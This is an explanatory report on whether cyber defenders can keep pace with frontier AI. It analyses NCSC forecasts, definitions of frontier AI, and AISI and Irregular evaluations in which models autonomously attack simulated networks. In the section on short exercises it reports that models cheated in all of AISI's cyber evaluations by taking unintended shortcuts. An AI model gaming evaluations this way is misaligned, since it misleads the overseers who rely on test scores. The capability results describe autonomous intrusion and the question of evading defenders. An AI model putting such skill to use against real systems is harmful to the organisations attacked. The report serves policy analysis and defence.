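# Frontier AI and cyber defence: can defenders keep pace?

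## What does "frontier AI" mean in cyber security?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write prose, translate, work through mathematics and write computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train them on enormous quantities of text and other data. Cyber security is the practice of protecting IT systems and their data from unauthorised access, interference and use, according to a definition quoted in 2026 by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. Frontier AI is relevant to cyber security because a model that reads code well can spot mistakes in it, and attackers often use such mistakes to break into computers.

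Attackers and defenders both want that ability, attackers to find mistakes they can use to break in and defenders to find and repair them. Much therefore depends on who finds a mistake first and how fast the repair reaches the machines that need it. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade. In November 2026 it followed this with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. Nobody can test the 2025 judgement without defining "frontier AI" and "keeping pace", and neither term has a settled meaning.

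### A label that moves

The glossary of NCSC's 2025 assessment describes frontier AI as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced systems" over a wide variety of tasks. Because the comparison is with "today's" systems, a model that qualified when NCSC published the glossary no longer qualifies once something better appears, even if the model itself hasn't changed. In April 2026 security agencies were writing about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra far more capable at finding ways into a network.

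*The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes frontier AI as "the most advanced models of AI software" and then discusses their ability to discover flaws in software products. The guidance distinguishes Mythos Preview from other frontier models. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attack code by itself, whereas other frontier models could find flaws but could not automatically produce the attack code. In April 2026, the term "frontier AI" therefore covered models that differed in their ability to produce attack code automatically, the difference that matters most to network defenders.

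The term came into policy in 2023 with a different emphasis. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used it for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included offensive cyber capability on a catastrophic scale. They chose the word "could" because they wanted safety duties to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They thought the models then in use did not yet qualify.

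Three months later the UK government adopted the term for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but dropped danger from the definition. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, defined it as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, then mainly the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), adds a date to this definition, and NCSC's glossary entry looks like a shortened version of it. *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, brought danger partly back into the definition by including narrow AI systems with harmful capabilities, and named cyber security and biotechnology as areas of special concern. A program that only found software flaws, but did so better than any other, could therefore count as frontier AI under the declaration but not under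 NCSC's glossary.

### Rank, computing power or measured skill

The NCSC and the UK government define frontier AI by how models rank against each other. This definition is easy to understand and never goes out of date, but it shows only which models are ahead. The best model would count as frontier even if it were harmless, and a model overtaken by a newer one remains just as useful to an attacker. Anderljung and colleagues use a test of danger instead, under which a model can stop being a frontier model because society's defences against it have improved.

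Lawmakers prefer a measurable definition, such as the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a threshold of 10^26 operations and estimated that this much computing would cost close to $100 million or more. Developers know before training begins roughly how much computing a planned model will need, and small laboratories stay well below the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's legislators chose 10^26 in their frontier AI act of September 2025 and counted later fine-tuning towards the total.

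A fixed threshold becomes outdated because the same number of operations produces more ability every year. Research that the UK government cited in 2023 estimated that better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed each year. If that rate held, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take an eighth as many in 2026, about 1.25 × 10^25, which is far below California's threshold. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested lowering the threshold by formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also noted that someone could avoid the threshold by taking an openly released model from just under it and training it further.

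A third approach is to measure what a model can do to a computer system. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, does this with two thresholds for cyber security. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well defended target. It reaches "Critical" if, given tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems. Defenders can act on these descriptions. But OpenAI both writes the thresholds and judges whether its own models have crossed them, and "reasonably well defended" is open to interpretation.

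In a joint statement in 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and worked faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. They gave no measurements to support this. AISI's finding about Mythos Preview that April was narrower. According to POST, AISI found that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems.

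Despite these faults, people in cyber security need measures of skill, because neither rank nor computing power predicts it well. A model can become good at hacking without being trained to hack. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that skill in writing and debugging code carries over to finding vulnerabilities. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a bigger model will do at predicting the next word of a text, the task on which developers train it, but not which abilities will come with the improvement. The UK government noted that users often discover these abilities only after release. Some researchers think that apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring and would look gradual on a finer scale. They may be right, but the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for defenders, because attack code that almost works does not let an attacker in.

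The other reason is tooling. A model on its own answers a request with text. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in software that prompts it to plan, lets it run programs and feeds the results back so that it can try again. The UK government's paper calls this software a "scaffold". A better scaffold can improve the whole system without any change to the model, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training. So an attacker with an older model and good tools may be more dangerous than one with the newest model and no tools.

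Older models also have practical advantages. Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and run it without the developer's supervision. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reported in November 2026 that NCSC had observed Russian cyber actors adapting and retraining open models rather than building their own. Tools do not make up for every difference between models, though. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. It is sensible to use "frontier" only for the leading models, always with a date, and to assess separately what a given model with given tools can do to a given target.

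### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose that in 2021 a programmer at a small company makes a mistake in a program that medical clinics use to exchange documents. In certain circumstances the program sends a file without checking who requested it, and nobody notices for five years. The mistake is a vulnerability, a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

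On 2 March 2026 a researcher finds the mistake and tells the company privately. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, meaning no fix exists. (Security specialists also use the word for an exploit of such a flaw.) If a criminal had found the flaw first, every clinic with the program would have been open to attack.

On 14 April the company releases a patch (an update that corrects the mistake) and publishes a notice. The flaw gets an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a public list that gives each known flaw a standard identifier so that people in different countries and organisations can be sure they mean the same one. The flaw is now an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that many systems have not yet installed. Clinics learn from the notice that they need the update, and attackers learn that there is a flaw to look for.

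The first attack comes on 18 April, so the time to exploit is four days. If attackers had struck on 4 April, before the notice, the figure would be minus ten. One clinic installs the update on 16 April, so its patch gap, the period when a fix exists but the system does not have it, is two days. Another clinic waits for a maintenance weekend on 30 May. Its patch gap is 46 days, and attackers are using the flaw for the last 42 of them. A third clinic runs an old version that the company no longer supports, and never receives a patch.

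AI can help both defenders and attackers by shortening the five years before discovery, the weeks the company spent writing the patch, and the four days the attackers needed. It does less to shorten the clinic's wait for its maintenance weekend. Some weaknesses never go through this cycle. If a clinic leaves a server open by mistake or writes a faulty program for its own use, there will usually be no CVE entry and no supplier to send a patch, so CVE counts understate the number of ways attackers can get in.

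### The stages of an intrusion

An attack seldom ends once the attacker has used a flaw. Security analysts divide an intrusion into stages. The best-known scheme is the seven-stage "kill chain" that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, and other schemes have more stages. Here is a simpler version, with one of the unpatched clinics as the victim.

| Stage | What happens at the clinic |
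|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker learns that the clinic runs the document program and that outsiders can reach it |
| Initial access | The attacker gets in, here through the flaw; a stolen password or a deceived employee would also do |
| Foothold | The attacker makes sure of being able to return |
| Higher privileges | The attacker gains the rights of an administrator |
| Movement through the network | The attacker goes from the document server to the machines that hold patient records and backups |
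| Final objective | The attacker copies the records, locks them for ransom or stops the clinic working |

The attacker generally has to get through all of these stages, and a defender who stops the attack at any one of them can prevent the worst, so a late patch is not always a disaster. A general statement that AI "helps attackers" is hard to use because AI can help a lot at one stage and only slightly at another. In its earlier assessment of January 2024, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, NCSC rated how much AI would help with each activity and expected it to help most with social engineering, the deception of people into giving access.

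### What "keeping pace" can mean

The NCSC's 2025 assessment uses "keeping pace" loosely. It refers to systems keeping pace with AI-enabled threats, and to keeping pace with frontier AI capabilities and with their unpredictable spread. Other bodies' uses differ more widely, and three senses are worth separating.

Keeping pace can mean matching attackers' tools, so that defenders work with models about as capable as the ones attackers use. AISI and NCSC had this meaning in mind in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. The natural measure is the number of months between one side getting a capability and the other getting it.

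Matching attackers' speed is a different demand. The FCA and its partners suggested automated defences that can "operate at comparable speed to AI-driven attacks", and NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations in December 2026 to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Defenders can measure their speed by comparing the patch gap with the time to exploit, or by counting the hours before anyone notices an intruder. Good tools help, but a hospital with the best model can still take six weeks to install an update.

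In the remaining sense, defenders keep pace if the harm from attacks stays level or falls, whatever tools either side has. This comes closest to cyber resilience, which the UK government defines, in wording quoted by POST, as an organisation's ability to keep delivering its services and protecting its data "despite cyber security events". The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* recommends that businesses "keep pace" through basic measures, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, none of which requires owning an AI model. A clinic that takes its document server off the public internet may avoid harm without matching the attackers' tools or speed. A bank with excellent tools can still suffer losses because of a careless supplier.

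Losses are also the hardest of the three to measure. POST records 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the NCSC's annual review for 2025, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade body, gives 80 for 2026. Yet techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that the 2026 review's central message was that the threat had grown faster than the UK's defences. Both can be true because the number of incidents doesn't measure the damage they cause. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which caused severe and prolonged disruption, counts the same as any other incident.

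NCSC's judgement of May 2025 combines two of these senses. In its view, controlling losses over a decade depends on matching what attackers can do, whether in tools or in speed, which is a causal claim that could be wrong.

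## Why is keeping pace with frontier AI said to be critical to cyber resilience?

NCSC published its judgement on 7 May 2025, the opening day of its CYBERUK conference. Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the paper, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. NCSC's analysts drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources but gave no references, so people outside government can check their reasoning but not their evidence. By December 2026 they could also check some of the forecasts.

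### The argument in steps

The analysts did not number their argument. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI speeds up the search for flaws and the writing of exploits. NCSC thought it highly likely that AI's most significant effect on cyber security would come from this.
2. Attackers already exploit flaws within days of disclosure, and AI will almost certainly shorten that time.
3. AI also helps developers and system owners to secure their systems, but there is only a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for defence by 2027.
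4. A divide will therefore almost certainly open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.
5. If defences lag or do not change, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.
6. Keeping pace with frontier AI will therefore almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come.

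Two other NCSC judgements support the argument but aren't essential to it. NCSC thought it highly likely that more states and criminals would get AI-enabled intrusion tools, partly because skilled criminals would sell them as a service. It also thought organisations that connect AI systems to their networks would almost certainly give attackers more ways in.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. NCSC's dated forecasts all stop at 2027, but its conclusion runs to about 2035. The conclusion depends on an unstated premise that AI will keep improving attacks faster than ordinary security measures can make up for. That is plausible, but "almost certainly" is a strong claim to base on it.

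### What the probability words mean

NCSC uses these words in a fixed sense, taken from the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for the UK government's intelligence analysts.

| Term | Approximate range | Example from the 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
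| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | (not used) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, if defences lag |
| Likely | 55–75% | Technical surprise |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Wider access to AI-enabled intrusion tools |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | A divide between systems that keep pace and those that do not |

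On the yardstick, a "realistic possibility" is a little less than an even chance, which is higher than many readers would assume. So although NCSC said keeping pace would "almost certainly be critical" to cyber resilience, it thought critical systems were slightly more likely than not to avoid becoming more vulnerable by 2027, even if defences lagged.

The yardstick also allows a rough check on the argument. NCSC was nearly certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws, that it would shorten the time to exploit, and that access to defensive AI would not be universal. If each forecast were exactly 95% likely, the chance of all three coming true would be between 85% and 95%, depending on how closely they are connected. That falls short of "almost certain" unless they always hold or fail together. Either the analysts put each forecast well above 95%, or they had other grounds for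 the conclusion.

NCSC's forecast about critical systems applies only "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations" (measures that make an attack harder or limit its damage). NCSC did not estimate how likely defences were to fall behind in this way. Suppose, for illustration, that a lag is 70% likely, and that the chance of critical systems becoming more vulnerable is 45% with a lag and 10% without one. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 35%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick. The condition also makes the forecast hard to score, because if organisations take the warning seriously and improve their defences, the forecast no longer applies and nobody learns whether it was right.

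### Which steps hold up

Only two parts of the argument describe the situation in May 2025, and the rest is forecast or inferred from forecasts. NCSC stated as fact that the time between disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk to days. It also judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study victims, look for flaws, deceive people, write basic malware (malicious software) and sort through stolen data.

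The claim that AI speeds up the search for flaws is the safest of these, and defenders have found the same in their own work. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, NCSC used frontier AI to look for flaws in government code and found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK. Some of these may turn out to be harmless, so the figure is better evidence that AI searches quickly than that it searches well.

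A shorter time to exploit does harm only where defenders are slower than attackers. Cutting that time from four days to two matters a great deal to an organisation that patches once a month, but little to one whose supplier's updates install automatically overnight.

Hardly any tool reaches every organisation within two years, so we can infer little about how many will go without from the forecast that there is only a "remote chance" of universal access. The argument depends on a large proportion of systems missing out, which is a separate claim. Access also doesn't guarantee protection. A small charity with a licence for an excellent model is no safer if it has nobody to operate it. Organisations can also benefit from AI they don't have themselves, because their software is safer if the company that makes it uses AI to remove flaws before release. If suppliers did this widely, many organisations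 could stay secure without keeping pace themselves, and the divide NCSC predicted would be much narrower.

Keeping pace may also not be critical if basic measures turn out to be enough, and the evidence on this is mixed. *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (ITPro, 2026) reports that, according to NCSC's Annual Review for 2026, 88% of incidents in large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing (deceptive messages), misuse of valid accounts or remote services. Defenders have known about all four for years and have measures against each. This is evidence against needing to match attackers' AI models, but organisations may still need to match their speed, because AI lets attackers search for these openings faster and more cheaply.

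The claim that keeping pace is critical is hard to test. A company that fell behind and suffered a breach would support it, and so would a company that kept up and stayed safe. The evidence against it would be a large group of organisations that ignored frontier AI for years and fared no worse than the rest.

### How the forecasts fared

NCSC's most specific forecast was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027. By December 2026 this had held up worse than any of its other judgements, as the two Astra models had succeeded on AISI's hardest simulated network. If NCSC meant that nobody was likely to develop a system able to carry out such an attack, someone had done so or come very close. If it meant an attack on a real organisation, whether one had happened depends largely on how much a person did in each case and on what counts as "advanced", which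 NCSC did not define.

IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026) reports that one attacker used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to break into nine Mexican public bodies and automate much of the work. The account is third-hand, since it relies on another outlet's report of research by the firm Gambit Security. The attack was not fully automated, so it fits the mix of human and machine work that NCSC expected. It fits less well with the judgement that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, and GPT-4.1 was already on sale when NCSC published its paper.

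The automation forecast was defensible, since an event with a probability of 25–35% should happen about three times in ten. The assessment's next sentence, which said without any hedge that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", is harder to defend. If AI improved faster than NCSC expected, defenders have less time to adapt, so keeping pace is more urgent. But NCSC's misjudgement of the nineteen months after the assessment is also a reason to have less confidence in its analysts' views about the next ten years.

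Other forecasts did better. NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack and not to create new ones, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, described events in the same way in November 2026, though here the agency is assessing its own forecast. There is less evidence of the predicted rise in the frequency and intensity of attacks. The number of nationally significant incidents fell between the 2025 and 2026 reviews, and Horne expected the "unprecedented rise" in incidents in "the coming months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The press release for the 2025 assessment gave a period of two years, so the forecast still has until about May 2027 to come true.

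### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The heads of the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and UK cyber security centres signed it, along with two American officials from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. They wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", transforming both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

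Journalists reported a more definite prediction than the signatories made. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, wrote for CNN that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to be broadly available to the public within the year. The signatories wrote neither. They predicted that models would beat expectations, but did not say whose expectations or how this would be measured, and gave no probabilities or evidence. Although their statement sounds much more urgent than NCSC's 2025 paper, it is therefore weaker support for urgency.

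Some of these capabilities already existed at the time of the statement. Shortly before it, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to CyberScoop, older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already match the capabilities that persuaded the administration to act. The forecast of "months" was too late for these capabilities but about right for the strongest ones, since AISI reported its Astra results within six months of the statement.

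The two timescales are compatible because "months" refers to how soon the models improve, and NCSC's "decade" to how long defenders will have to cope with the results. The practical advice was almost entirely conventional: expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, control who has access, and rehearse for incidents. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies acknowledged that none of it was new. They also urged defenders to use AI, but said that success would not come from having the most tools.

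### NCSC's assessment of November 2026

NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* on 3 November 2026 alongside its Annual Review, *State of the Cyber Nation*. The assessment is the third in a series, after papers published in January 2024 and May 2025. The first covered two years and the second ran to 2027, but NCSC replaced each before its period ended.

| Subject | May 2025, looking to 2027 | November 2026, looking to 2028 |
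|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | A realistic possibility that critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag | Highly likely that a ransomware attack on it involves AI-powered malware |
| Hostile states | Only the most capable can use AI's full potential | Russia and China, among others, will use AI routinely |
| Methods | Existing methods improve; few new ones | No new methods; attackers exploit old weaknesses at far greater scale |
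| Defenders | Almost certainly a divide over keeping pace | A widening gap between organisations that use AI for defence and those with weak security |

NCSC's forecasts of just under 50% and 80–90% are not directly comparable because they concern different things. The first, which was conditional on defences lagging, was that systems would become more vulnerable, which is a broad change. The 2026 forecast drops that condition and concerns ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays), which is one kind of attack. A single incident would make it come true, even if the AI component did little and the victim recovered the same day. Accounts of the wording also differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that NCSC wrote "highly likely", but techUK's summary has "likely", which the yardstick puts at 55–75%.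 RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June NCSC had used "likely" for a different event, the use of AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028.

The change in emphasis matters more than the change in numbers. Between 2025 and 2026, the concern shifted from defenders falling behind a new technology to organisations having tolerated old weaknesses for too long. Horne blamed "tech on the cheap", meaning systems kept running after their makers had stopped supporting them, postponed upgrades, and access granted for convenience. If he is right, many organisations could become much safer by fixing these weaknesses, without using frontier AI at all, but AI means they can no longer put off the work as they used to.

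### Do the agencies have reasons to sound the alarm?

A sceptic can point out that security agencies gain from public worry about security. On 24 October 2026, ten days before the Annual Review, the government announced new funding for cyber and AI security. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it included £60 million for a national Cyber Shield, £70 million for a centre to track exposed systems, £120 million for AISI and £40 million for a unit to deal with uncontrolled AI agents. Another £24 million for public sector defences brings the total to £314 million. The announcement also included an AI security centre in Manchester for NCSC to run. Agencies also have a reason to err towards warning, because people criticise them far more for failing to warn of an attack than for a false alarm.

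The agencies' publicity supports the sceptic's case better than their budgets do, and it is less reliable than their assessments. In its 2025 assessment, NCSC wrote that there was "a risk" that AI developers would put quick release ahead of security, without quantifying it. In the press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, NCSC wrote that developers "will almost certainly" do so, which on its own scale means a probability of at least 95%. The headline also left out the condition about lagging defences. Similarly, NCSC's website carried the 2026 forecast of a ransomware attack under the headline *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

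Agreement from others only partly answers the suspicion that these warnings are exaggerated. CyberScoop noted that the Five Eyes warning matched what outside experts had been saying for months, but many of them sell security services, and AISI itself gained from the October funding. NCSC's record is better evidence against exaggeration. In May 2025 it called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely and insisted that AI would mostly improve old methods, which an agency trying to frighten people would hardly have done. It turned out to have underestimated AI on automation.

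The usual final argument for the advice is that it does little harm if the alarm is false, since organisations should patch their systems and retire old equipment anyway. This is true of those basic measures, but less true of expensive AI products that a worried board might buy instead. The advice would also be the same whether AI were improving quickly or slowly, so being sensible doesn't make it evidence for the forecasts.

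## How good are the strongest models at breaking into computer systems?

The strongest evidence against NCSC's 2025 forecast about automated attacks came on 1 December 2026, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models had taken over a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The implications for a real company depend on how testers measure a model's skill at attacking, and some of their methods are much closer to a real attack than others.

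### Short exercises

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, which security professionals also use for training and competitions. The tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", inside a deliberately flawed program or server, and the contestant must find a way in to read it. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises in April 2026. A year earlier, no model had solved any at that level.

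These exercises are easy to score, but they overstate a model's skill because the model starts with the information that there is a flaw to find. Models also cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. When a model reaches the flag by a shortcut the testers overlooked, its score overstates its skill at the intended task, though the ability to find such shortcuts could also help an attacker.

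AISI also uses short, self-contained tasks to measure how long a job a model can manage by itself. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, runs the models on all of them, and works out the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose estimated time horizon is 16 minutes.

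In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The new estimate implies that the horizon grows almost sixfold a year, up from a little under threefold.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about eight months later, by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of more than a year. AISI could not say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a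 faster trend.

The estimate has other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The trend also rests on few models, though leaving out any one of them (before Mythos Preview) still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. Software engineering time horizons measured by METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling every 4.2 months, which is some support from a different set of tasks.

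AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word) so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The figures are useful for judging the speed of progress, but they understate what an attacker could do by paying for more tokens. The longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, and by May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models' abilities.

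### Flaws in real software

Exploit-writing benchmarks test whether a model can write working attack code for a flaw. If the flaw is already public, the model's training data may have included information about it, which testers call contamination.

Finding unknown flaws in real products avoids much of that problem. Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, does this in a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July:

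| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well models do. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either the labels reflect human standards of difficulty that don't apply to models, or there were too few challenges for the smaller differences to mean much. The bottom row shows that in September 2026, one of the strongest models available still could not find and use some flaws in real systems.

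### Simulated networks

A real intrusion is longer than any of these exercises because an attacker has to move between machines and recover when something fails. Testers imitate this on cyber ranges. In AISI's range The Last Ones, a model starts without a password and has to reach a protected database, which takes 32 steps across four sections of a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder.

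In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. In a May post, AISI reported three successes in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its figure for GPT-5.5 supersedes the two in ten reported earlier by The Decoder.

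An increase from three successes to six in so few attempts could easily be chance. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence that the newer version had improved. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. The April failure was weak evidence of the model's skill with industrial equipment because, as AISI noted, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Anthropic had not launched a new model between the two tests, so a model's name and launch date do not fully identify the version tested.

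Both ranges were easy targets. The networks were small and undefended, and the models began with access to them. The testers had also planted a route through the networks, so a sceptic could say that the models had only found what was put there for them.

AISI's Zero Energy test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, network management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and that NCSC helped review its security design. Its protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine to detect attacks. The testers told each model only to gain administrator control of the research area, and they did not deliberately build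 in a route to it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many news reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are a better guide. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to attack a network with the time needed to build one. A fair comparison would need the time a human expert takes to attack the same network.

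The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate may be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries. Even so, the result surprised the people who built the range. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

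Both Astra models got through by forming hypotheses about the hardened systems, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This behaviour weakens the argument that models only repeat attacks they have read about, at least for these two models on this network.

The jump from no successes to a perfect record probably exaggerates the change in skill, because runs get no credit for partial progress. AISI said GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Irregular found a large improvement, though a smaller one, on CyScenarioBench, a separate set of multi-stage attacks, where the average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

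AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unknown how well Anthropic's and Google's newest models would do. Comparisons between the Astra models and Mythos Preview use results from different ranges, and AISI cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

### The starting point

Zero Energy is a flawed test of breaking in because a network misconfiguration let the models reach the company's internal systems from the beginning. The testers had meant them to start outside the protected systems and compromise the outward-facing machines first. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI described their position as one of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

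The Last Ones and Cooling Tower do not test entry from outside either. All three ranges therefore provide evidence about the middle of an intrusion, when the attacker gains higher privileges and moves through the network, but very little about initial access. A model might find the usual ways in, such as deceptive messages and misused accounts, easier or harder than the inside of Zero Energy. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version.

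The ranges also don't test the last stage of an attack. The models won once they controlled the research area, without having to copy data, stop the company working or keep their access for a week.

### No defenders

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI monitoring them. AISI's earlier ranges lacked even defensive tools and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. The models therefore had little reason to be quiet, and we can't tell from the results whether they would escape notice if they tried. NCSC's Peter Haigh made this point in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which NCSC published on the same day as AISI's results. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as writing that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

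A security team that noticed an intruder and shut it out within five hours would have stopped even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, but a team that took a day would have been too late to stop the typical one. Many organisations have no security team, or have one that works only office hours. For them, the lack of defenders in the test matters less, and Zero Energy is a more realistic picture of what an intruder would face.

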